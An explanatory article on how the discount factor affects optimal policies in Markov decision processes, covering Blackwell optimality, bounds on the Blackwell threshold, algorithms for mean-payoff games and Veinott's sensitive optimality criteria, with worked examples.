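# The patient-agent limit: how the choice of discount changes what counts as optimal behaviour

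## Discounting, average reward and what it means for an agent to be patient

A discount factor, written γ, sets how much a decision-maker cares about later rewards relative to earlier ones. It is at least 0 and less than 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A reward two steps away has a quarter of the weight of a reward now if γ = 0.5, and almost the same weight if γ = 0.999. Economists and operations researchers use discount factors, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards.

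The patient-agent limit is what happens as the discount factor γ approaches one. Often, a very patient agent should simply maximise its long-run reward. But "long-run reward" can be defined precisely in several ways, and in some problems these definitions lead to different optimal behaviour or don't single out any behaviour.

### The agent, its environment and its policy

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time t the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward that depends on both (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. For a shopkeeper, the state might be the stock on the shelves, the action the size of tomorrow's order, and the reward the day's takings less costs. Most of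 the results below concern finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless otherwise stated.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, allow a policy to depend on the whole history and to randomise. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. If it also never randomises, it assigns one action to each state, so an MDP with 10 states and 3 actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such policies. For any fixed γ, one policy in this finite set is at least as good from every starting state as every other policy, including those that use the history or randomise.

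"Good" here means discounted value, the expected sum

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If every reward were 1, the sum would be 1/(1−γ).

How far ahead does such an agent look? There is no step at which the weights drop to zero, so the answer needs a convention. The weights from step h onward add up to γ^h/(1−γ), which is a fraction γ^h of the total. Setting that fraction to one half gives

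h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ),

the number of steps until half the weight is used up. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon this way. Other authors use the name for 1/(1−γ), among them *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The two quantities grow together, and for γ near one the second is about 1.44 times the first.

| γ | Half-weight horizon, in steps | 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
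|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 |

Under this kind of discounting, called geometric, the horizon stays the same length however long the agent has been running. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 69 steps ahead on its first step and on its millionth. Other discount sequences (lists of weights) can make the horizon grow as the agent ages. The advantage of a constant horizon is that the agent never has a reason to revise a plan merely because time has passed. The drawback is that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter gives the example that looking 5 moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess.

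### Two reasons to discount

The first of two reasons to discount is that the agent, or whoever it acts for, prefers rewards sooner. Economists usually interpret discounting this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this interpretation to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single constant discount factor from conditions on preferences. These include impatience and stationarity, which means that only the relative delay between rewards matters, not the calendar date. People often depart from this pattern, and *Why wait?* (2026) lists some departures documented in laboratory studies, such as discount rates that fall with delay and preferences that reverse as a reward draws near.

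Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give other cases in which the discount is part of the problem itself. Money may earn interest at a rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. Or something outside the agent's control may end the process, with a constant probability of 1−γ at each step. A reward t steps away then arrives only if the process lasts that long, which has probability γ^t, so an agent that adds up its expected rewards without discounting behaves exactly like one that discounts. In that case, the half-weight horizon is the agent's median remaining lifetime.

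The second reason is mathematical convenience. Discounting keeps an infinite sum finite. The standard method of solving an MDP repeatedly improves a guess at the value of each state, and discounting makes these guesses converge to a single answer because each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Reinforcement learning researchers often treat γ as a convenience of this kind, a setting to tune.

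The purpose of letting γ go to one depends on the reason for discounting. If γ describes a real preference, we are comparing a series of different agents, each more patient than the last. If γ is a convenience, the undiscounted problem is the intended one, and values of γ below one give approximations to it.

### Keeping the numbers finite

The undiscounted problem can't be stated by setting γ to 1. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a discounted value of 10 at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and the value grows without bound as γ approaches 1. A policy that earns 0.5 at every step has half that value for every γ below 1. At γ = 1 both totals are infinite, so they no longer show that the first policy is better, even though it earns twice as much at every step.

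Multiplying the discounted sum by (1−γ) fixes this. The weights become (1−γ), (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, which add up to one. The normalised value is therefore a weighted average of the rewards and stays on the scale of a single reward. The two policies above now score 1 and 0.5 at every γ.

For any fixed γ, multiplying values by 1−γ only changes their units and cannot alter which policy is best. The units do matter when comparing different values of γ. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, find that the number of sampled transitions needed to compute a policy whose discounted value is within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to 1/((1−γ)³ε²). If ε is fixed on the raw scale, going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies this number by a thousand. But an error of fixed size on the normalised scale corresponds to a raw error that grows like 1/(1−γ), so two of the three powers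 cancel and the same change in γ multiplies the number by only ten.

The other way to treat early and late rewards alike is to drop the discount and average the rewards. The gain of a policy is its long-run average reward per step, defined as the expected total reward over the first T steps divided by T, in the limit as T goes to infinity. In a finite MDP this limit exists for every stationary policy.

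As γ goes to one, the normalised value of any stationary policy in a finite MDP tends to its gain, because neighbouring steps come to have nearly equal weight and no single step has much. For example, a policy that earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever has a gain of 1/2 and a normalised value of 1/(1+γ), which is 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and 0.503 at γ = 0.99. One can therefore look for a policy with high gain by solving a discounted problem with γ close to one. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) builds its method on this approximation, and Zurek and Chen show that, with a suitably tuned γ, the approach needs as few samples as any method that fixes its sampling plan in advance, up to a constant factor.

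Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that the gain does not depend on anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step forever has a gain of 1, the same as a policy that earns 1 per step from the start. The bias, which is roughly the sum over all steps of a policy's reward minus its gain, distinguishes such policies.

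Both treatments go back to the early years of the subject. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the general method of solving such problems by working from the value of later states to the value of earlier ones. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, many experts count Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games from the same decade as the first study of MDPs, since an MDP is a stochastic game with one player. Ronald Howard's 1960 book began the systematic study of MDPs and examined the average-reward criterion. Two years later, the statistician David Blackwell published "Discrete dynamic programming". Its abstract, reprinted by Celebratio, credits Howard with solving the discounted problem and calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult". Blackwell treated the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted problems.

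### Best values and best policies

Blackwell's approach leaves open whether to take the limit of the best value or of the best policy. For each γ, the best value is the highest normalised value that any policy achieves from a given state. In a finite MDP, it always converges as γ goes to one. To take the limit of the best policy, one finds the policy that achieves the highest value for each γ, then asks whether these policies settle on a single policy as γ goes to one and how good that policy is.

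Blackwell proved that in a finite MDP some stationary policy is optimal for every γ close enough to one, a property now called Blackwell optimality. An action can preserve the best value in the limit as γ tends to one without being optimal for γ near one. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore uses two sets of actions for each state, those that preserve the limiting best value and those that are optimal for all γ near one. Suppose two actions lead to the same state, but one gives a reward of 1 on the way and the other gives none. Taking the unrewarded action loses exactly 1−γ in normalised value. This loss is positive for every γ below one, so only the rewarded action is in the second set. The loss is zero in the limit, so both actions are in the first.

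With infinitely many policies, the gap can be much worse. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and if it does so at step k, it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k. With a lifespan of m steps and no discounting, it should wait until the last step. As the lifespan goes to infinity, the best total reward approaches 1, but the best policies approach the rule "never take the action", which earns 0. The gap between the limit of the best values and the value of the limiting policy is therefore as large as possible. Hutter warns that the limiting policy as γ approaches 1 can perform just as poorly.

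### Three ways to take the limit

So far the agent has known its environment, and only γ (or the lifespan) has varied. Much of the literature is about agents that have to learn, where the time the agent has already spent acting also varies. Results that all seem to be about a patient agent in the long run may take these two limits in different orders. The difference is clearest in environments where a mistake can be permanent.

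A trap is a set of states that the agent can't leave and where the best reward it can achieve is lower than before it entered. In a communicating environment, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, so there are no traps. Zurek and Chen measure how well connected such an environment is by its diameter, the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another using the fastest policy for that pair.

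Kosoy gives a minimal example of a trap, with two states. In the first state, action a gives the agent a reward of 1 and keeps it there. Action b sends it to the second state, where it receives a reward of 0 forever, whatever it does.

An agent that knows the rules takes a forever and has a normalised value of 1 at every γ. If it instead takes a for 100 steps and then b, it falls into the trap and loses γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and 0.90 at γ = 0.999. In another environment, an agent that earns nothing for its first 100 steps and then 1 per step forever loses 1−γ¹⁰⁰, which is 0.63 at γ = 0.99 and 0.10 at γ = 0.999. As γ goes to one, the loss from the delay goes to zero, while the loss from the trap goes to one. In a communicating environment of diameter D, every mistake is like the delay, because the agent can always travel back. Being in the wrong state lowers its normalised value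 by at most D(1−γ).

Another approach is to keep γ, and therefore the agent's horizon, fixed and consider the value of everything from step k onward as k goes to infinity. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, an earlier paper on agents in unknown environments, does this to avoid a fixed end date. The limit need not exist. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … at γ = 0.9, the normalised value from step k alternates between 0.526 and 0.474, although the long-run average reward and the limit of the value as γ goes to one are both 1/2. Hutter proved that when the long-run average and the limit of the discounted value from step k both exist, they are equal.

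Guarantees for learning agents often take this form. Leike (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, studies an agent that repeatedly draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and acts as if the hypothesis were true. As time goes to infinity, the agent's value converges in mean to the optimal value. But "optimal" here means the best still available from wherever the agent has ended up. In Kosoy's two-state problem, every policy that doesn't randomise meets this standard, because it either never takes b and does as well as possible, or takes b at some point, after which no policy can do better than 0.

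Regret is a learner's shortfall, counted from the first step, against a policy that knew the environment from the start. As γ goes to one, more steps carry weight, so the learner has longer to profit from what it finds out, but its early mistakes still count. Suppose one of two actions, a and b, leads permanently to a trap, and the agent doesn't know which. If it picks a with probability p on its first move, its normalised regret is at least 1−p when a is safe and at least p when b is safe, so in one of the two cases it is at least 1/2. This bound holds at every γ, so more patience doesn't help. Leike therefore also has to assume that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes before convergence of value yields a useful bound on regret.

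Kosoy keeps the traps but lets the agent delegate some decisions to an adviser who never falls into one and has some minimum chance of choosing a best action. For a finite set of candidate environments, normalised regret is then at most a constant times (1−γ)^(1/4). This bound vanishes slowly as γ goes to one. Halving it requires 1−γ to shrink sixteenfold, which, starting from γ = 0.999, lengthens the half-weight horizon from 693 steps to about 11,000. Each γ also needs its own policy, so the improvement is across a series of agents, each designed for a longer future than the last. The theorem does not guarantee that any one of them gets better the longer it runs.

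## A choice among three actions whose best answer changes with the discount factor

Blackwell's theorem leaves open how close to one γ has to be before a single policy stays optimal, and how the optimal policy can change at lower values of γ. A small example by Grand-Clément and Petrik shows that it can change irregularly as γ increases.

The agent makes a single choice among three actions, and nothing is random. Action one gives a reward of 1 at once. Action two gives 0, then 6, then −8. Action three gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. Whatever it chose, the agent then stays in a final state and receives 0 forever. The discounted values are

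- action one: 1
- action two: 6γ − 8γ²
- action three: (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ²

These are raw values, without the factor 1−γ.

Actions two and three both offer a gain at the second step and a loss at the third. A very impatient agent gives little weight to the gain, and a very patient one gives nearly full weight to the loss, so action two can beat action one only at intermediate values of γ. Setting action two's value, 6γ − 8γ², equal to action one's value of 1 gives 8γ² − 6γ + 1 = 0, or (4γ − 1)(2γ − 1) = 0. The two actions are therefore equally good at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and action two is better in between. Its lead is largest at γ = 3/8, where it is worth 1.125.

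Action three falls short of action one by

1 − (8/3)γ + (16/9)γ² = (1 − (4/3)γ)².

This square is zero at γ = 3/4 and positive everywhere else, so action three ties with action one at γ = 3/4 and is worse at every other discount factor.

| γ | Action one | Action two | Action three | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | one |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | one, two |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 | two |
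| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | one, two |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | one, three |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | one |
| 0.99 | 1 | −1.90 | 0.90 | one |

As the discount factor γ rises, the optimal choice changes from action one to action two, then back to action one. When γ is above 3/4, only action one is optimal, so it is the only Blackwell-optimal choice.

All three actions end in the same state with reward 0, so they all have zero gain and are all average-optimal. Average reward therefore can't pick out the Blackwell-optimal action. Grand-Clément and Petrik remark in their February 2023 preprint that the rival policy, which ties at 3/4, is neither Blackwell-optimal nor average-optimal. The second claim is wrong for this example, and they dropped it from the version published at NeurIPS later that year. The bias does separate the three actions. Because the gain is zero, it equals the undiscounted total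 reward, which is 1, −2 and 8/9 for the three actions.

### Why a Blackwell-optimal policy exists

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some γ₀ < 1 such that no other policy does better from any starting state whenever γ₀ ≤ γ < 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy. The proof is short, and the later results on thresholds use parts of it.

Fix a stationary policy in an MDP with n states. Write r for the list of rewards it earns in each state, P for the table of its transition probabilities, and V for the list of its discounted values. The value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = r + γPV, or

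(I − γP)V = r,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as one determinant divided by another. The entries of the matrix are linear in γ, so both determinants are polynomials in γ, and the one in the denominator is never zero for γ below one. The value of a policy from a given state is therefore a rational function of γ, meaning a ratio of two polynomials.

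From any given state, the difference between two policies' values is also a rational function of γ, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. The numerator is a polynomial, so it is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. The two policies therefore have equal values either at every γ or at only finitely many.

A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there are finitely many crossing points. Let γ̄ be the largest crossing point below one. Above γ̄, no policy can overtake another, because their values vary continuously and would have to cross first. A policy that is optimal at any γ between γ̄ and one therefore remains optimal as γ increases towards one, which makes it Blackwell-optimal.

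In the three-action example, the values of actions one and two cross at discount factors of 1/4 and 1/2, those of actions one and three touch at 3/4, and those of actions two and three cross at 15/28, or about 0.54. Above 3/4, the largest of these discount factors, action one is always the only optimal choice.

By the same reasoning, any two Blackwell-optimal policies have equal values at every γ, because their values are equal on an interval below one, which contains infinitely many points. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, if one Blackwell-optimal policy does badly for an impatient agent, they all do. In the example, an agent with γ = 3/8 loses 0.125 by following action one, and no other Blackwell-optimal policy would avoid the loss.

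### When one policy is safe and when every answer is

Action one is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, and every policy that is optimal at some γ above 3/4 is Blackwell-optimal. The first statement is about a policy we have already identified. Someone who doesn't yet know the Blackwell-optimal policy and hopes to find it by solving a discounted problem needs the second, because it covers any answer a solver might return.

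Suppose this person sets γ = 3/4, reasoning that it is safely above 1/2. The solver may return action three, which is optimal at γ = 3/4 but worth 1/9 less than action one as γ goes to one. The Blackwell threshold, the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, is 3/4 here. Grand-Clément and Petrik introduced the threshold for MDPs under the name "Blackwell discount factor". They argue that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, overlooked the difference and treated the lower number as sufficient.

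The two numbers can differ only because of isolated ties. Above 1/2, action one is always among the best, so a rival can at most tie with it. Small changes to the rewards can turn such a tie into a win for the rival. If the last reward of action three rises by 0.01, from about −1.778 to −1.768, action three becomes strictly best for γ between 0.698 and 0.811. The point from which action one stays optimal then jumps from 0.5 to 0.811, while the Blackwell threshold moves only from 0.75 to 0.811. The lower number is therefore risky to rely on when the rewards are estimates.

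The best action can also change many more times than it does here. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of points between 0 and 1, placed anywhere, there is an MDP with two actions whose best action switches at exactly those points. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem, and the other starts a fixed sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The sequence has the value r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, which can be any polynomial in γ, so the rewards can be chosen to make the value cross 1 at those points.

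The reward sequence 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21, −2.60 (rounded) gives switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The sequence is best between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and the immediate reward is best elsewhere. The sequence never wins by more than about 0.004, which is small compared with the rewards. Still, the theorem rules out the natural method of finding a Blackwell-optimal policy by raising γ until the answer stops changing, because the next switch could be at 0.9999. One needs a bound on the threshold to know when to stop.

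### How close to one is close enough

No single γ below 1 is high enough to recover the patient agent's optimal policy in every MDP, even among tiny ones. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, the agent can stay where it is and receive 0, or receive −1 for moving to a state that gives a small reward ε at every step from then on. Moving is worth −1 + εγ/(1−γ), which is positive when γ is above 1/(1+ε). This threshold is about 0.990 for ε = 0.01 and 0.999 for ε = 0.001. Any useful bound on the threshold must therefore depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities are specified.

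Suppose that the n-state MDP has whole-number rewards between −W and W, and that its transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. The crossing points in the existence proof are then roots of polynomials with integer coefficients. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that each of these polynomials also has a root at γ = 1. A theorem that Rump published in 1979 gives a minimum distance between different roots of such a polynomial, in terms of its degree and the size of its coefficients. This root-separation argument shows that the largest crossing point lies at least that far below one.

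The bound they obtained in 2023 is that the threshold is below 1 − η, with

1/η = 2N^(N/2+2) · (L+1)^N, where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2n · WM · M^(2n) · 4^n.

Here N is the polynomial's degree and L is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The result holds for every finite MDP with such rewards and probabilities, but 1/η can be enormous. For ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, it is about 10²⁷⁴.

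*Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) lowered this bound by controlling the coefficients better and using stronger separation results. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, October 2026) lowered it much further with two changes to the argument.

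One change is to compare fewer policies. A policy is optimal at a given γ if and only if no change to its action in a single state improves it, so it is enough to study crossings between policies that differ in only one state. The polynomials for these crossings have degree at most n − 1 instead of 2n − 1.

The other change is to replace γ by the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ, which goes to zero as γ goes to one. We now need to keep a root away from zero, which we can do with a bound by Cauchy. We can divide the polynomial by a power of ρ, if necessary, to make its constant term nonzero. This term is an integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. If no coefficient exceeds H in absolute value, the remaining terms add up to at most H(ρ + ρ² + …) = Hρ/(1−ρ) in absolute value, which is less than 1 when ρ is below 1/(H+1). They then cannot cancel the constant term, so the polynomial has no root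 between 0 and 1/(H+1).

Allamigeon and colleagues also limit H, by counting certain tree-like subgraphs of the transition diagram. The result is

1/ρ ≤ 4W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

at the threshold, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Since 1/(1−γ) = 1 + 1/ρ, this limits 1/(1−γ) as well. The table shows what the successive results give for the ten-state case above.

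| Result | 1/(1−γ) at the Blackwell threshold |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, upper bound | at most about 10²⁷⁴ |
| Gaubert and colleagues, upper bound | at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, upper bound | at most 946,177 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, hardest known instance | 521 |

The last row comes from a problem designed to have a high threshold. We can picture it as a ladder with n positions. At the bottom, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0, or lose 2W − 1 of reward to try to climb. Each attempt to climb a rung succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom, where it faces the same choice again. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per time step forever.

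An attempt reaches the top with probability 1/M^(n−1), and being at the top is worth about 1/(1−γ). An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if 1/(1−γ) is larger than roughly (2W−1) · M^(n−1). With a fee of 1 and a 1/2 chance of success at each rung, that bound is 2^(n−1). For ten positions, the exact threshold is γ ≈ 0.9981, which corresponds to a half-weight horizon of 361 steps. For thirty positions, 1/(1−γ) must exceed 500 million. The climbing policy has a gain of 1 and staying put has a gain of 0, so a discount factor that looks very close to one can still give the wrong policy for an agent that cares only about long-run average reward.

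So 1/(1−γ) must sometimes be exponential in the number of states. Earlier constructions had reached growth of about 2^(n/3). The new upper and lower bounds share the factor M^(n−1) and differ mainly by the binomial coefficient, which is 462 in the ten-state case. Closing this gap remains an open problem.

If every transition in the ladder is deterministic, M = 1, and the required value of 1/(1−γ) no longer grows exponentially with n. For the deterministic case, Allamigeon and colleagues therefore use a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial with a root very near one. With W fixed, the required value can still exceed exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for infinitely many n, where c is a positive constant. The best upper bound is of order exp(c′√n log n), where c′ is another constant. Maximising only the average reward requires much less patience. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result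 by Zwick and Paterson that 1/(1−γ) = 8Wn³ is then enough in the deterministic case.

### Finding the policy, alone or against an opponent

An exponentially large 1/(1−γ) is a problem for some algorithms. The usual iterative methods for discounted MDPs have running-time guarantees that grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors. But a discounted MDP can also be written as a linear program, and the time needed to solve that depends on how many digits it takes to write γ down, which is far smaller than 1/(1−γ) itself, since even 10²⁷⁴ has only 275 digits.

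Grand-Clément and Petrik compute a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time by setting γ to their bound and solving one linear program. This takes on the order of n⁵A²Q arithmetic operations for n states, A actions and input data of Q bits. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal, so the same computation solves the average-reward problem without any assumption about how the states are connected.

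Their preprint describes an earlier polynomial-time method for MDPs, which O'Sullivan and Veinott published in 2017. It solves 3(n+1) linear programs in sequence, each depending on the ones before. An older method runs the simplex algorithm on power series instead of numbers. It finds every interval of γ on which the optimal policy stays the same, but with no guarantee on how long that takes.

The problem is harder with two players. In a perfect-information stochastic game, one of the two players chooses the action in each state. One player tries to maximise the discounted sum of rewards and the other tries to minimise it. A pair of policies is optimal if neither player can gain by deviating alone. Liggett and Lippman showed in 1969 that Blackwell-optimal pairs exist, by much the same argument as before. The bounds of Allamigeon and colleagues also carry over, because fixing one player's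 policy leaves an MDP for the other.

The fast algorithm didn't carry over. As of June 2025, the methods for discounted games with the best dependence on γ still needed a number of steps proportional to 1/(1−γ). Gaubert and colleagues noted that month that their bounds therefore gave no polynomial-time algorithm for Blackwell-optimal pairs, nor even a quasipolynomial one. (Quasipolynomial time, such as exp((log n)³), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.) Another approach is to treat γ as a symbol and improve policies term by term, but this can take exponential time, even in deterministic games.

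The average-reward version of the deterministic game, called a mean-payoff game, has been a well-known puzzle for decades. As recently as March 2026, Ohlmann (2026) wrote in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* that no deterministic subexponential algorithm was known. Soleymani and Farina (2026) gave one that autumn in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. They treat the values of a discounted game as the fixed point of a map that multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. Applying the map repeatedly takes about 1/(1−γ) rounds. Their algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the fixed point and cuts an eighth off every side in each round, so its running time depends on γ only through the logarithm of 1/(1−γ).

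This solves discounted and mean-payoff games in quasipolynomial time, including games with chance moves. Soleymani and Farina also report that, at about the same time, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games that use the games' special structure. Combined with the bound on the threshold, their result gives a quasipolynomial method for finding Blackwell-optimal pairs. One picks a γ above the bound, computes the values of the discounted game, and derives the policies from them.

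The policies are easy to read off only because the game is discounted. Given the discounted value of every state, a player takes the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, prove that no polynomial-time method can recover optimal strategies from the values under average reward unless mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time. Up to polynomial factors, knowing the value of every position in a mean-payoff game does not help in finding the optimal strategies. Finding them becomes easy again if suitable biases are also known.

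Whether these games can be solved in polynomial time remains open. In a mean-payoff game, a short certificate can prove whether or not a position's value reaches a given level, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding this. Dorfman and Zwick describe the problem as one of the simplest with this status. Two-player discounted games have the same status when γ is part of the input. The deterministic mean-payoff problem is easy with only one player, because it amounts to finding the cycle with the best average reward in a graph.

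Hard instances may be rare. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) uses the Blackwell threshold to show that deterministic games take polynomial time to solve on average after small random changes to the input. If the players move simultaneously, however, 1/(1−γ) may have to be much larger than in any of these games. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a result that it may have to be doubly exponential in the number of states, even for average-reward optimality alone.

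### Worst cases and aversion to risk

The existence proof requires a finite number of policies whose values cross only finitely many times as the discount factor changes. One of these conditions can fail when a problem has infinitely many states or actions, or when a finite problem has an unusual objective.

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and it judges each policy by the worst case in that set. If the set is a separate polyhedron for each state and action, the worst case is always at one of finitely many corners. The original proof then works with few changes, and Grand-Clément and Petrik extend their threshold and its bound to this case. For more general sets, the proof can fail. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example where the values of two actions cross infinitely often as γ goes to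 one. Neither action stays optimal, so there is no Blackwell-optimal policy, although both actions are average-optimal.

If an agent is averse to risk, its optimal policy may no longer come from a finite list. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) considers an agent that maximises (1/θ) ln E[exp(θS)], where S is the discounted sum of rewards and θ is a fixed nonzero risk parameter. A negative θ penalises uncertainty about S, and as θ goes to zero the criterion becomes the ordinary expected value. Discounting multiplies the reward at step n by γⁿ, so the agent acts at that step as if its risk parameter were θγⁿ. It therefore becomes steadily less sensitive to risk, and its optimal rule for choosing actions can change from one step to the next. There are infinitely many policies that change over time in this way.

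The two had proved with Bäuerle in 2024 that a modified version of Blackwell's theorem still holds. They state it here for MDPs in which every action can lead from any state to any other in one step, though weaker conditions also suffice. For each step n, there is a γₙ below one such that, for every γ above γₙ, the rule the discounted agent uses at step n would maximise the risk-sensitive long-run average if used forever. Because γₙ may depend on n, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a single discount factor works for all steps.

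The order of the limits therefore matters. For a fixed γ, the agent eventually settles on a rule that suits someone almost indifferent to risk. But as γ goes to one, the rule it uses at any given step becomes one that suits its original θ. In a three-state example that Pitera and Stettner work out, these rules differ when θ is far enough from zero. The agent starts with the rule for its original θ and later switches permanently to the other, and the time of the switch goes to infinity as γ goes to one.

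## Two options with the same long-run average

An agent must choose once between options A and B. On the first step, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. Both give 1 on every later step. A is better, but a single reward does not affect the gain, so both options have a gain of 1 and are average-optimal.

Their raw discounted values are

- option A: 10 + γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) + 9
- option B: γ/(1−γ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1

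Each option is worth as much as earning 1 forever plus a constant, its bias, which is 9 for A and −1 for B. The difference of 10 is the same at every γ, so A is better however patient the agent is.

Now let B give a reward of 1 + θ per step after the first. B is better when the discounted value of the extra reward, θγ/(1−γ), exceeds 10, which happens when γ is above 10/(10+θ).

| θ | B is better for γ above | Half-weight horizon at that γ, in steps |
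|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9901 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.9990 | 693 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 6,932 |
| 0 | never | – |

The Blackwell-optimal choice therefore jumps at θ = 0. For any positive θ, however small, a sufficiently patient agent should choose B, but no agent should choose B when θ is exactly 0.

### Splitting a value into gain, bias and smaller terms

Any stationary policy in a finite MDP has a value that splits in the same way. Let g be its gain from the starting state and r_t its expected reward at step t. If we write each reward as g + (r_t − g), the discounted sum becomes

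V = g/(1−γ) + Σ γᵗ(r_t − g).

As γ goes to one, the second sum tends to the bias, h. Hence

V = g/(1−γ) + h + e(γ),

where the error e(γ) goes to zero as γ goes to one. Blackwell proved this in his 1962 paper.

For options A and B, the bias is the sum of all the differences between reward and gain. If the rewards keep alternating, that sum may not converge, and the bias is then the long-run average of the running totals. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, compares a loop that pays 2, 0, 2, 0, … with one that pays 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Both have a gain of 1. In the first loop, the running total of reward minus gain goes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the bias is 1/2. In the second loop it is −1/2. Discounting gives the same biases, since the discounted values are exactly 1/(1−γ) + 1/(1+γ) and 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1+γ), and their second terms approach 1/2 and −1/2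 as γ approaches 1.

The error term also has structure. For γ near one, γᵗ is about 1 − t(1−γ), so the leading part of e(γ) is

−(1−γ) Σ t(r_t − g),

again with averaging where the sum does not settle. Here each reward counts in proportion to how late it comes. Compare the streams 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, …. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, because both pay 1 in total. Their values are 1 and γ, and γ = 1 − (1−γ), so the coefficient of (1−γ) is 0 for the first stream and −1 for the second. The earlier reward is better at every γ below one, but at γ = 0.999 the difference is only 0.001.

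### Veinott's ladder

In 1969 Arthur Veinott, an operations researcher, turned this expansion into a series of optimality criteria, now called sensitive optimality. For d = −1, 0, 1, 2, …, a policy π is d-sensitive optimal if, against every other policy π′ and from every starting state,

lim inf (V_π − V_π′)/(1−γ)^d ≥ 0 as γ goes to one.

At d = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in gain. At d = 0, a policy must have the highest gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias. Each further increase of 1 in d multiplies the remaining difference by another 1/(1−γ), which adds one more coefficient of the expansion to the comparison.

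| d | What decides | A pair first separated at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | gain | option A and option B with θ = 0.01 |
| 0 | bias | option A and option B with θ = 0 |
| 1 | next coefficient | 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … |

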